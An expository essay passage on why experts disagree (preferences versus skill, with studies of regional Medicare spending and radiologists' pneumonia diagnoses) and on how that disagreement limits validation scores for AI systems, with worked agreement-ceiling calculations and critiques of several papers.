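Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, used doctors' moves to break down the half of regional variation attributed to place. When a doctor moved, the amount of care they gave per patient shifted only about 40% of the way towards the new region's average. The researchers then combined doctors' and patients' moves with data on who treated whom to estimate the separate contributions of patients, doctors and the "practice environment", which includes hospital capacity, ownership and local norms. Patients accounted for about half of the difference between high-use and low-use regions, doctors for at least a third, and the environment for less than 15%.

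Of the third of the regional difference attributed to doctors, two fifths arose because some regions have more specialists. That leaves about a fifth of the regional difference to doctors in the same specialty who practise differently. In cardiology, individual doctors explained little and the environment explained more, perhaps because a cardiologist can use a catheter laboratory only if there is one nearby. Doctors who move also take their beliefs, training and skill with them, as well as their values. Badinski and colleagues measure the combined effect of these and do not try to separate them.

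Neither set of percentages applies directly to a panel of experts, because both studies compare regional averages. Two colleagues on one ward can disagree on half of their patients even if their region has the same average as the next one.

### The same imaginary patient

A vignette is a short written case. Every doctor who reads it considers the same patient, so differences between patients can't explain differences in the answers. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), Cutler, Skinner and colleagues used vignettes to ask cardiologists and primary care doctors how they would manage elderly people with serious chronic disease. They also asked the doctors about money, fear of lawsuits, and pressure from patients and colleagues. Separately, they asked Medicare enrollees how much intensive or palliative care they would want.

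Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended more intensive care than guidelines supported, and "comforters" if they consistently recommended palliative care for the very severely ill. Across 74 regions, the shares of cowboys and comforters, together with how often doctors asked patients to return for routine visits, explained roughly 60% of the variation in end-of-life spending. Patients' stated wishes explained much less. Few doctors reported making decisions purely for money, and fear of lawsuits did not predict what doctors recommended. Cutler and colleagues calculate that as much as 35% of end-of-life spending in Medicare, and 12% of Medicare spending overall, came from doctors' beliefs that were not justified by patients' wishes or clinical evidence.

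That is a large share, but "beliefs" is used broadly here. A cowboy who recommends intensive treatment for a dying patient may overestimate its chance of working. Another may know that the chance is 2% and think it worth taking. The vignettes recorded what doctors would do but not the chance of success they had in mind, and Cutler and colleagues note that their surveys do not capture "deep" preference parameters. The difference hardly matters to a health economist studying why Medicare costs so much, but it matters to a developer who wants to learn doctors' values, because information about the true odds should change only the first cowboy's mind.

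The design has other gaps. Cutler and colleagues assume that doctors' answers are "all in", meaning that a doctor who is short of beds in practice answers as though beds were short in the vignette. If doctors instead answered as they would in an exam, the vignettes would leave out much of what drives real decisions. Adding financial and organisational factors to the analysis explained little more, which fits the assumption. The researchers also could not link doctors to their own patients, so they matched doctors' answers with patients' answers and spending by region. The 35% figure is therefore an extrapolation from a correlation across regions, and nobody has shown that spending would fall by that much if the cowboys changed their minds.

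### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Researchers can sometimes find out later whether a doctor was right about pneumonia, because a patient whom a radiologist wrongly clears will often come back. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) used these return visits to separate skill from preferences in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022. They analysed chest X-rays from emergency departments in the American veterans' health system (about 5.5 million before exclusions), which 3,199 radiologists had read.

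Chan and colleagues first examined how X-rays were assigned to radiologists. Hospitals generally gave each one to whichever radiologist was on duty, so radiologists who worked in the same place at similar times should have seen about the same proportion of patients with pneumonia. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, because nobody deliberately randomized the X-rays but the result should be much the same. The researchers checked this using 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders, which strongly predicted which patients would get a diagnosis but barely predicted which radiologist would read the scan. The assumption is essential because, as they point out in Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a radiologist who received sicker patients could diagnose more and miss more than an equally skilled colleague.

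Next they calculated each radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients who were diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share who went home without a diagnosis and then received one within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

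Now suppose that all radiologists were equally skilled, meaning they would rank the same X-rays in the same order of suspicion and differ only in how far down the list they diagnosed pneumonia. A radiologist who went further down would diagnose everyone a stricter colleague did, plus some others. Diagnosing those others would reduce the number of misses if any of them had pneumonia and leave it unchanged if none did, so diagnosing more patients could never lead to more missed cases.

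On average, the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also sent more people home with untreated pneumonia. The pattern was even stronger in the 44 hospital sites where patients' ages showed no sign of uneven assignment. If the radiologists were equally skilled, this would mean that a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the antibiotics that follow, make people more likely to return with pneumonia. The sensible conclusion is that the radiologists who diagnosed more were reading less accurately, which requires no assumption about anyone's preferences.

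### Three readers with the same preferences

It may seem odd that less accurate radiologists would diagnose more people, rather than just different people. The reason is that they are usually more worried about missing pneumonia than about giving someone unnecessary antibiotics. Chan and colleagues estimate that the average radiologist regards a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient has pneumonia with probability p, clearing the patient has an expected cost of 6.71 × p, and diagnosing pneumonia has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Diagnosis is the better choice when

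p > 1 / (1 + 6.71) ≈ 0.13

This is the decision threshold, the probability of disease above which the radiologist acts.

Three hypothetical readers all use this threshold of 13% on the same 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have pneumonia. The first reads X-rays perfectly, sees a risk of 100% in the ill patients and 0% in the others, and diagnoses 150. The second can get no information from an X-ray, sees a risk of 15% in everybody, and diagnoses all 1,000. The third can sort the patients into 400 whose X-rays look suspicious, of whom 130 have pneumonia, and 600 whose X-rays look clear, of whom 20 have it. The risks in the two groups are about 33% and 3%, so this reader diagnoses the 400.

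| Reader | Diagnosed | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly informed | 400 | 270 | 20 |
| No information | 1,000 | 850 | 0 |

All three readers have the same preferences, but the partly informed one diagnoses more people than the perfect reader and also misses more cases. The same pattern appears in the veterans' hospitals.

A developer who assumed the two readers were equally skilled would infer very different preferences. Suppose the developer's own model put the risk at 1% for the healthiest-looking patients and at 40% for the 150th most suspicious. The uninformed reader treats even the healthiest-looking patients, so the developer would infer a threshold of 1% or lower, which means that a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The perfect reader stops after 150 patients, so the developer would infer a threshold of about 40%, which makes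 a miss only 1.5 times as bad. Both inferences would be wrong, even though they would fit the data well.

The perfect reader's decisions reveal almost nothing about preferences. Someone who thought a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, or only half as bad, would diagnose the same 150 people. The uninformed reader's decisions reveal only that the threshold is below 15%, which means this reader considers a miss more than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Experts' preferences affect their decisions only when they are unsure, which happens less often with better experts.

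Lower skill doesn't always lead to more diagnoses, though. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the uninformed reader would see a 5% risk in everyone and diagnose nobody. Chan and colleagues estimated a similar rate in the veterans' data, 5.1% of the patients at risk. But most of the radiologists read well enough to avoid this extreme, and within their range of skill, greater accuracy mostly meant fewer diagnoses.

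The example also shows why making experts decide alike can be harmful. If a hospital allowed the partly informed reader only 150 diagnoses, this reader could do no better than pick 150 of the 400 suspicious cases at random. That would catch about 49 people with pneumonia and miss about 101, compared with 20 misses without the limit. Chan and colleagues simulated a related policy, a single cutoff for all radiologists, and found that it would reduce false alarms but increase misses enough to leave patients worse off overall.

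### How much of the variation was skill

To put numbers on skill and preferences, Chan and colleagues had to add a model. Each radiologist receives a signal about how ill the patient is, and skill is the correlation between that signal and the truth. It averaged 0.85, and ran from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The relative cost of a miss ran from 5.60 to 7.91, which puts most radiologists' thresholds between about 11% and 15%. If all radiologists had average skill and kept their own preferences, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. If they all had average preferences and kept their own skill, diagnosis rates would vary 29% less and miss rates about as much as before. (The percentages need not add up to 100, since each comes from a separate simulation in which the other source of variation remains.)

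These estimates are less secure than the finding that skill varies. The model assumes that the signals follow a normal distribution, and that radiologists know how accurate they are and choose the best threshold for that accuracy. A radiologist who overestimated their own accuracy would appear to have unusual preferences, and so would one whose hospital rewarded caution. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and define "preferences" as any departure from the threshold that would be best for society given the radiologist's skill. "Skill" also includes effort and how clearly the radiologist explains a finding to the doctor who ordered the scan. Finally, false alarms can't be observed directly, because a patient who gets antibiotics and recovers might or might not have had pneumonia.

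According to Chan and colleagues, one earlier research group assumed that all doctors ranked patients equally well and attributed the variation in their decisions to thresholds, while another assumed equal preferences and attributed it to skill. Doctors with the same preferences may also decide differently because they differ in skill at carrying out a treatment. A more skilled surgeon might reasonably operate on patients whom a less skilled colleague would not, though both want the same thing for them. Currie and Macleod (2018) show that skill at carrying out a treatment can be distinguished from skill at diagnosis, and find that doctors whose decisions respond more to the patient's condition get better results.

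### Clinicians who override a recommendation

Most tests of inferred preferences use only decisions or comparisons, with no later outcome, such as a patient returning with pneumonia, to show that a decision was wrong. It is unclear how well decisions or comparisons alone can separate differences in preference from other causes of disagreement.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from cases where a clinician rejects or changes an AI system's recommendation. Each override seems to show that an expert preferred one action to another for a real patient. The paper's main example is a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that helps keep people with heart failure out of hospital. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts the recommendation. A recently trained nurse practitioner agrees that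 the drug is right but has never started anyone on it, so she refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the experienced doctor's decision reflects much of an opinion about it.

Singh and colleagues sort clinicians' overrides of the system's recommendations by cause. The clinician may know something about the patient that isn't in the record, disagree on the merits, lack time, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to do what the system recommends. Only disagreement on the merits should directly change the system's estimate of what is valuable. But clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system has to infer the cause from patterns.

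To do so, the framework adds a capability score κ, between 0 and 1, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁κ)(R(a′) − R(r))))

Here r is the recommended action, a′ is the clinician's alternative, and R is the value of each action. β₀ and β₁ are positive constants, so a clinician with a higher κ picks the more valuable action more reliably. Training also gives more weight to answers from clinicians with a higher κ. Singh and colleagues want to avoid "suppression bias", in which a system stops making a correct recommendation because most clinicians find it too hard to carry out.

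The weights prevent this only if they favor capable clinicians strongly enough. Suppose, as in the paper's example, that 70 of 100 clinicians lack the skill and override, while 30 capable ones accept. If a less capable clinician's answer counts half as much as a capable one's, the overrides still win 35 to 30. If it counts a quarter as much, they lose 17.5 to 30.

The formula also does not fit well the case it was designed for. As κ falls, the probability that a clinician accepts a better recommendation falls towards 50% but never below it, so even the least capable clinician should accept one more than half the time. Yet in another of the paper's illustrations, early-career nurse practitioners override the SGLT2 recommendation 80% of the time, although it is right for about 85% of the patients. If they tossed a coin for those 85% and correctly rejected the recommendation for the rest, they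 would override it only 57.5% of the time. People who lack confidence in a procedure avoid it consistently, so a model of their choices needs a separate term for that avoidance.

The most serious difficulty is how the system learns κ. It alternates between two steps. First it holds its estimate of the values fixed and scores each clinician by how well those values predict the clinician's decisions. Then it holds the scores fixed and re-estimates the values, giving most of the weight to clinicians who scored well. A highly skilled clinician with unusual values would be hard to predict, and so would score low and lose influence in every round. Singh and colleagues write that the overrides left unexplained at the end are "by definition" due to something other than value, and primarily to capability, which excludes the possibility that a capable minority has different values.

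Singh and colleagues recognise that the procedure is circular and propose checking the finished model against patient outcomes. This again requires outcome data and a way to tell whether the override caused the outcome. They also say that clinicians must differ in capability, or the data can't reveal it, and that the most capable ones must not share a bias, or the weights will amplify it. The percentages in the examples are illustrative, and they have yet to report the tests of the framework's predictions.

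### What repeated answers reveal

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove what comparisons can and cannot reveal under any method. In their model, every expert has a stable disposition towards each question. On a given occasion, the expert may favour A, favour B, or have no strict preference because the options seem equal or impossible to compare. If the form requires a choice, an expert with no strict preference picks A or B with equal probability.

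Suppose a hospital asks its doctors whether to discharge a certain patient or keep her another night, and the anonymous answers split 50–50. As with the Bradley–Terry model, this could mean that the doctors firmly disagree or that each of them wavers. It could also mean that nobody has a preference and they are all guessing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many doctors answer, because the data determine only the average across doctors. The distinction matters because a system might reasonably adapt to each doctor if they firmly disagree, average out the wavering if each of them wavers, and ask for more information or leave the choice open if nobody has a preference.

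Asking the same doctors again reveals how firm the split is. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance between doctors in their average answers. Then

τ / 2 = how often two randomly chosen doctors disagree − how often one doctor changes their answer

This calculation extends the one for two radiologists in the previous section to a population. If two doctors disagree 50% of the time but a doctor who is asked again changes their answer only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1, and most of the disagreement is lasting. If doctors also change their own answers 50% of the time, τ is 0 and there is no lasting disagreement. Adding a "no preference" option distinguishes wavering from indifference, which repeated questions alone can't do. Together, they recover the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of answers that express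 no preference.

The proofs depend on assumptions that real experts may break. Experts' dispositions must stay the same between the two rounds, so they can't learn anything relevant in between. Apart from the shared disposition, an expert's two answers must be independent. A doctor who remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent will make the disagreement look firmer than it is. The coin must also be fair, but a doctor with no view about discharge may well keep the patient to be safe. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to satisfy these assumptions.

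The amount of data needed could also be a problem. Their guarantee requires about 15,000 pairs of repeated answers and 61,000 single ones to be 95% sure of choosing the right response to one question when the true quantities lie 0.1 from the cutoffs between responses. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer answers would often be enough. Still, a hospital with 20 consultants would have to pool many similar questions and assume that the answers to them follow the same pattern.

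Even perfect data of this kind would not identify preferences. Suppose, in the pneumonia example, that half of a hospital's radiologists read X-rays perfectly and half can get no information from them. The perfect readers never diagnose a given healthy patient with pneumonia and the others always do, so nobody changes their answer when asked again and τ takes its maximum value of 1. Saravanan and colleagues suggest that a system should respond to such a firm split by adapting to each radiologist. But all the radiologists hold the same view of how bad a miss is, and adapting to the uninformed half would only preserve their mistakes. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that every lasting disagreement reflects legitimate differences in values.

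The answers don't include the risk that each expert perceived. If the radiologists wrote down the chance of pneumonia before deciding, the uninformed ones would write 15% for every patient and the perfect ones would write 0% or 100%, and a developer could see that their decisions were compatible with the same threshold. This requires no outcome data, but it relies on people reporting the probabilities they act on. It also works only for the part of a decision that depends on a probability. A radiologist who diagnoses at 10% because a missed case once led to a lawsuit would look the same as one who diagnoses at 10% out of concern for the patient.

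## How expert disagreement limits a validation score

When experts answer the same case differently, whether because of values, skill or mood, no single answer can match all of them. Every validation score therefore has an agreement ceiling, which is the highest expected score any system could reach against a given reference standard. The ceiling depends on how much the experts disagree and on whose answers make up the standard. It is usually lower when developers compare a system with a single expert than with the majority of a panel.

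### One yes/no question

Suppose a share p of a large pool of experts would say yes to some question, such as whether to discharge a patient, and the rest would say no. Two experts picked at random both say yes with probability p × p, and both say no with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So

P(two experts agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Now compare a system with one random expert. If the system says yes, it matches with probability p, and if it says no, with probability 1 − p. The best it can do is give the more popular answer:

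highest possible match = max(p, 1 − p)

A system that always gives the majority answer matches an expert at least as often as two experts agree with each other. If a share p of experts would say yes, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the system's match rate. The two rates are equal only if the experts are unanimous or evenly split. If 60% would say yes, two experts agree 52% of the time, and a system that always says yes matches an expert 60% of the time.

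A system can score eight points higher than the experts without having better judgment. If 60% of experts say yes and 40% say no, a system that always says yes will score 60%. A system that reproduced the experts' variation by saying yes at random 60% of the time would score 52%. The usual way of scoring therefore rewards a system for hiding disagreement that it may have learned accurately.

The limit also assumes that the system can't identify which expert's answers it will be scored against. If it can identify the expert and has learned how that expert tends to answer, it can score above the limit.

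### A hundred cases

Take 100 cases. On 70 of them, 95% of experts favour the same answer, and on the other 30 only 60% do. Two random experts agree on

- 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the easier cases
- 0.60² + 0.40² = 52% of the harder ones
- 0.7 × 90.5% + 0.3 × 52% = 79.0% overall

The best possible system always gives the most common expert answer, so it matches a randomly chosen expert on 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5% of cases.

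Suppose the developers instead ask five experts about each case and count the majority's answer as correct. The popular answer wins if at least three of the five give it, which happens with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

where p is now the share who favour the popular answer. This comes to 99.9% for the easier cases and 68.3% for the harder ones, so the best possible system matches the panel on 0.7 × 99.9% + 0.3 × 68.3% = 90.4% of cases. On nearly a third of the harder cases, the panel happens to have a majority for the less popular answer, and the system loses the point.

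An expert from outside the panel matches the panel's answers less often than the system does. On a harder case, the expert and the panel both give the popular answer with probability 0.6 × 0.683 = 0.410, and both give the unpopular one with probability 0.4 × 0.317 = 0.127, so they match 53.7% of the time. Over all 100 cases, they match 82.5% of the time.

| | Matches one random expert | Matches the majority of five |
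|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Best possible system | 84.5% | 90.4% |

The meaning of a headline such as "85% agreement with experts" therefore depends on whether the score was measured against single experts or a panel. Against single experts, 85% would be slightly above the ceiling, and the developers should suspect luck or a leak of the test answers. Against the panel, the ceiling would be more than five points above the score. A panel of 25 would raise the ceiling to about 95%, and larger panels would bring it closer to 100%, although 40% of experts would still reject the "correct" answer on 30 of the cases.

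Changing the standard can change a judge's validation score. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored the same 168 images. The people agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.531, and the judge's kappa with each of them was about the same, between 0.532 and 0.581. When the same judge answers were compared with the majority of the four, the kappa was 0.729, which was higher than for any pair of people.

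Comparing a system with people's average rating can make it look even better. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), people rating scientific figures came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while the system came within one point of their average 93.4% of the time. If two people rate a figure 2 and 4, they differ by two points, but a system that answers 3 matches their average exactly. The paper rightly warns that such scores do not show a superhuman ability to check captions.

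### Does interrater agreement cap machine performance?

A system can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another, though researchers often write that it can't. In the example, their claim would cap the system's agreement at 79.0%, which is too low against either standard.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the source of the claim that a system cannot score higher than the agreement between its human annotators. They quote six papers on language processing that make the claim without citing a source, and neither they nor a professional literature search service could find one. The service did find six papers reporting 20 systems that had scored higher than their annotators' agreement, with a median score of 0.836 against a median agreement of 0.75.

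This is enough to refute a universal claim, but it can't show how often systems exceed interrater agreement, because the service was looking for papers in which they did. Some of the comparisons are also loose. Most of the papers measured systems by F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of all positives that it finds. F1 and kappa are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark names in a long text, but not when they choose between two categories. One of the six papers was about detecting lies, which people do barely better than chance. The correct answers there presumably didn't come from the annotators' guesses, so the annotators' disagreement wouldn't have limited the score.

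*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show how a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each case had a single feature x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two simulated annotators independently labelled cases "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A simple statistical model was trained on 1,000 cases, half labelled by each annotator, and tested on 100 new cases labelled by both. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.67 between the model and the annotators and 0.58 between the two annotators. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16.

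The two formulas for a yes/no question predict almost exactly these numbers. Averaged over all values of x, p² + (1 − p)² is about 0.59 and max(p, 1 − p) is about 0.67. Yes and no are equally common here, so F1 should equal the plain matching rate. The model's only advantage was that it had learned to give the popular answer. Both annotators followed the same probabilities, so they could also have been one person on two different days. An expert's self-consistency therefore doesn't cap a system's score either.

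Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less favorable to the model. They varied the annotators' consistency and leniency, hid a relevant variable from the model, and added randomness to its answers. The model still beat the annotators in 46 of 54 combinations of these settings. In the other eight, the annotators used a variable that was hidden from the model. In seven of these, the model's answers were also partly random. In the eighth, the annotators shared one standard and applied it very consistently, so nearly every case had a clear popular answer, but the model lacked the information to find it.

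Real systems often lack such information. A discharge model may have the patient's blood pressure but no record of how frightened she looks or whether anyone is at home to look after her. This may be why most systems do not beat the annotators. Among the systems in Boguslav and Cohen's data that did not, the median score was 0.587 and the median agreement was 0.765. Across all their systems, scores tended to be higher where agreement was higher, with a correlation of 0.51. Low interrater agreement is therefore a reason to expect a low score, but it does not set an upper limit on the score.

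Richie and colleagues found that the model's lead over the annotators grew when one annotator was lenient and the other strict. The model learned a standard halfway between the two, which was closer to each annotator's standard than their standards were to each other. This should worry anyone who wants to infer preferences, because a developer might conclude from the score that the system had understood the experts unusually well, when it had learned a compromise that neither of them held.

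### Ratings on a scale

For numerical ratings, developers usually report the correlation between the system's ratings and the experts'. Suppose each rating is the sum of a true value and an independent error. The reliability R, which the ICC estimates, is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from the true values. Two raters have only the true values in common, so their ratings correlate at R. A system that knew every true value would correlate with one rater's ratings at

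maximum correlation = √R

Statisticians call this effect attenuation, because errors in the ratings weaken any correlation with them. The errors partly cancel in an average, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, two experts correlate at 0.30, while a perfect system correlates with either of them at √0.30 = 0.55. The mean of three experts has a reliability of 0.90 / 1.60 = 0.56, so the highest correlation a system can expect with that mean is √0.56 = 0.75. As with yes/no questions, a system can agree with an expert more closely than another expert does, and it can score higher still against a panel.

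*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies these formulas to people's ratings of how safe the places in a set of images felt. The reliability of one rating was only 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the highest possible correlation was 0.737, and the system reached 0.262, little more than a third of that. Against single ratings, the highest possible correlation was √0.138 = 0.37, and the system reached 0.125, also about a third. Dividing each score by its maximum made the two comparable. Because both scores were well below their maximums, disagreement between raters explained only part of the system's poor result.

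Correlation ignores differences in leniency, however. If one expert always rates two points lower than another, their ratings still correlate perfectly, but the gap lowers the ICC. A developer who uses the ICC to calculate the limit on a correlation should first remove the variance between raters from its denominator, or the calculated limit will be too low.

The figures in the example are close to those of the three psychiatrists who rated AI answers about mental health. On the scale for active listening, Jafari and colleagues found a reliability of 0.295 for one psychiatrist and 0.556 for the mean of all three. Whether the mean is a better standard depends on why they disagreed. If three nurses estimate a patient's weight by eye, their errors partly cancel, and the average comes closer to the true weight. But psychiatrists A and C applied different rules for boundaries, so their average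 does not estimate what either was trying to measure.

Adding more psychiatrists to the average would not remove this limit. The average of a hundred would be very stable, and a system might match it almost perfectly, but the system's correlation with any one psychiatrist would still be limited to about 0.55. A hospital would gain nothing from the better score if it wanted the system to act as its own psychiatrist would.

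The formulas also treat whatever the raters have in common as true. If three doctors trained in the same department and share a mistaken habit, the habit raises the reliability and the ceiling, and a system has to learn the mistake to reach that ceiling.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few experts

This section has so far assumed that p and R are known. In practice, developers estimate them from the few experts who answered each case, which can make the ceiling look higher than it is.

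For yes/no questions, the lowest possible error against a random expert is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all cases, where p is the probability that a random expert says yes. This error can be estimated by replacing p with the share of labellers who said yes, a method analysed in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022). *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that with a limited number of labellers, this estimate is never too high on average, and usually too low. With one labeller per case, the estimate is always zero because the share is always 0 or 1.

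Using five experts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They can't split more evenly than three to two, so the majority's share is never below 60%. On the 30 harder cases in the example, where the true share is 60%, the observed share would average 70%. A developer would estimate the ceiling on agreement with a single expert as 87.6% instead of 84.5%, and might work for months to gain three percentage points that can't be gained. The 70 easier cases add almost nothing to this error. Ushio and colleagues show that the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labellers when experts mostly agree, but can shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number when they are nearly evenly split.

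The people whose disagreement is used to estimate the lowest possible error must also work under the same conditions as the people who supply the reference answers. Ushio and colleagues found that, for a well-known set of small images, such an estimate was higher than the error of an existing model. The estimate was too high because its labellers had seen the images after shrinking, whereas the original labels effectively described the full-size pictures. A hospital could make the same mistake by measuring disagreement among doctors who read only a chart summary and then using it to set the ceiling for decisions made at the bedside.

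*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much the estimation method can matter. The main dataset contained short texts labelled for emotion, with about 3.4 labellers per text. Inoshita's estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on how they corrected for the small number of labellers and for careless answers. A share of 38% would leave the classifier plenty of room to improve, while 103% would mean it had already done better than any system could. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. Many medical datasets have no more labellers per case than this one, so a single figure for the ceiling is suspect unless it comes with a range.

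### When weak models look like experts

Disagreement among experts lowers high scores more than low ones, so experts and weak systems score similarly on contested cases. A coin toss matches a yes/no standard 50% of the time however much the experts disagree, but an expert's score falls towards 50% as the experts approach an even split.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model expert disagreement as a coin toss. If a share p of a panel chose the majority answer, they assume another expert will choose it with probability p, so that expert's expected accuracy is p. The chance of getting at least 80 of 100 cases right is about 1 in 60,000 when p is 0.6 and 99% when p is 0.9. An expert's low score may therefore reflect disagreement over the cases more than a lack of skill.

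Rare findings lower F1 further. Suppose a disease appears in 10 of 1,000 X-rays and a radiologist matches the majority 90% of the time on both the positive and the negative ones. The radiologist finds 9 of the 10 positives but also calls 99 of the 990 negatives positive, so only 9 of 108 positive answers are correct. F1 is about 0.15, for someone who is right nine times out of ten. (In practice, radiologists would probably agree more than that on the negatives.)

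Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford. A panel of five radiologists had read each X-ray to set the reference standard. The researchers compared three other radiologists, who had read the X-rays separately, with four general-purpose AI models on nine findings. These three radiologists matched the panel 95% of the time on average when it was unanimous and 63% of the time when it split three to two. The table shows the accuracy of these radiologists and two of the models at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

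| Panel's split | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The models trailed the radiologists by 26 points on the unanimous X-rays and by only 5 to 7 on the most contested ones. A test set with more contested X-rays would have made the models look close to expert level.

Some of the paper's evidence is weaker. It highlights enlarged hearts, a finding on which Gemini 3 seemed to match the radiologists overall (F1 of 0.66 against 0.68) but fell far behind on unanimous X-rays (0.35 against 0.70). Only about six of those 162 unanimous X-rays were positive, so a few mistakes could have produced the gap. The difference in accuracy was smaller, at 91% against 98%. A further test on mammograms included no independent doctor for comparison, and the "human" answers were drawn at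 random from the same labels that formed the standard. This guaranteed the simulated human a perfect score on unanimous cases.

A larger dataset supports the main point. For each of 9,815 pairs of sentences, five people judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or had no bearing on the other. On the pairs where all five agreed, the best of four language models beat the worst by 20 points (89% to 69%). Where only three agreed, the gap between them was 11 points (61% to 50%). *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) likewise found that an AI judge matched the most common answer among five annotators more often when more of them had given it.

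The coin-toss model treats the observed majority as the true one, a weakness that Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge. If 60% of all experts favour an answer, a panel of five will produce a majority for it only 68.3% of the time. An individual expert then matches an independent five-person majority about 54% of the time, as in the 100-case example, not 60%.

The panel's split is also only a rough guide to how divided experts really are. In the 100-case example, a three-to-two split might come from a truly contested case or, occasionally, from an easy one. Taking both possibilities into account, another expert would match the majority on about 55% of the cases with a three-to-two split, 79% of those with four to one, and 93% of the unanimous ones. The coin-toss model predicts 60%, 80% and 100%. The CheXpert radiologists did better than 60% on three-to-two splits, so the approximation did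 little harm there, but that depends on the mix of cases. (For unanimous panels, Elangovan and colleagues used 97% rather than 100%.)

They also argue, in response to Richie and colleagues, that models may outscore people by chance when p is 0.6. That is true of a single small test, but it does not explain the simulations, in which the model's lead held up over 100 repetitions and matched the formulas' predictions. The two papers are still compatible. A system that always gives the popular answer does beat individual experts on contested cases, but by so little that a modestly sized test can't distinguish it from a weak system that got lucky.

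Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement and giving most weight to the cases on which experts agree. This is good advice for testing whether a model can detect a pacemaker, but it has a serious drawback for inferred preferences. Experts' values mostly affect their decisions when a case is unclear, so the unanimous cases would reveal little about whether a system has learned how the experts make trade-offs. Contested cases provide that information, and they need tests designed for disagreement.

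### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Agreement with experts is different from being right, though the two are connected if a right answer exists. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove two results about the connection. The first limits how accurate experts can be on average:

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of experts)

Two experts who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one expert being right never makes another less likely to be right, experts with accuracies a and b are both right with probability at least a × b. Averaging this bound over all pairs in a large group shows that the square of the average accuracy can't exceed the average agreement. In the 100-case example, where experts agree 79.0% of the time, their average accuracy is at most √0.790 = 88.9%.

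The second result is that the system's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the panel's majority, provided that when the majority is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the majority's answer. If this minimum is higher than the experts' maximum, the system must be more accurate than the average expert, even though nobody knows the right answers.

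Xu and colleagues applied this to 10,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by five people. They calculated from the agreement between labellers that their average accuracy was at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by a more cautious calculation. One language model matched the majority on 91.9% of the pairs, so by this argument it was superhuman. They also checked the assumptions on a task with known answers, in which people had to find the most common colour or shape in simple images. The assumptions held there, but Xu and colleagues recommend using at least a few known answers to check them again for each new task.

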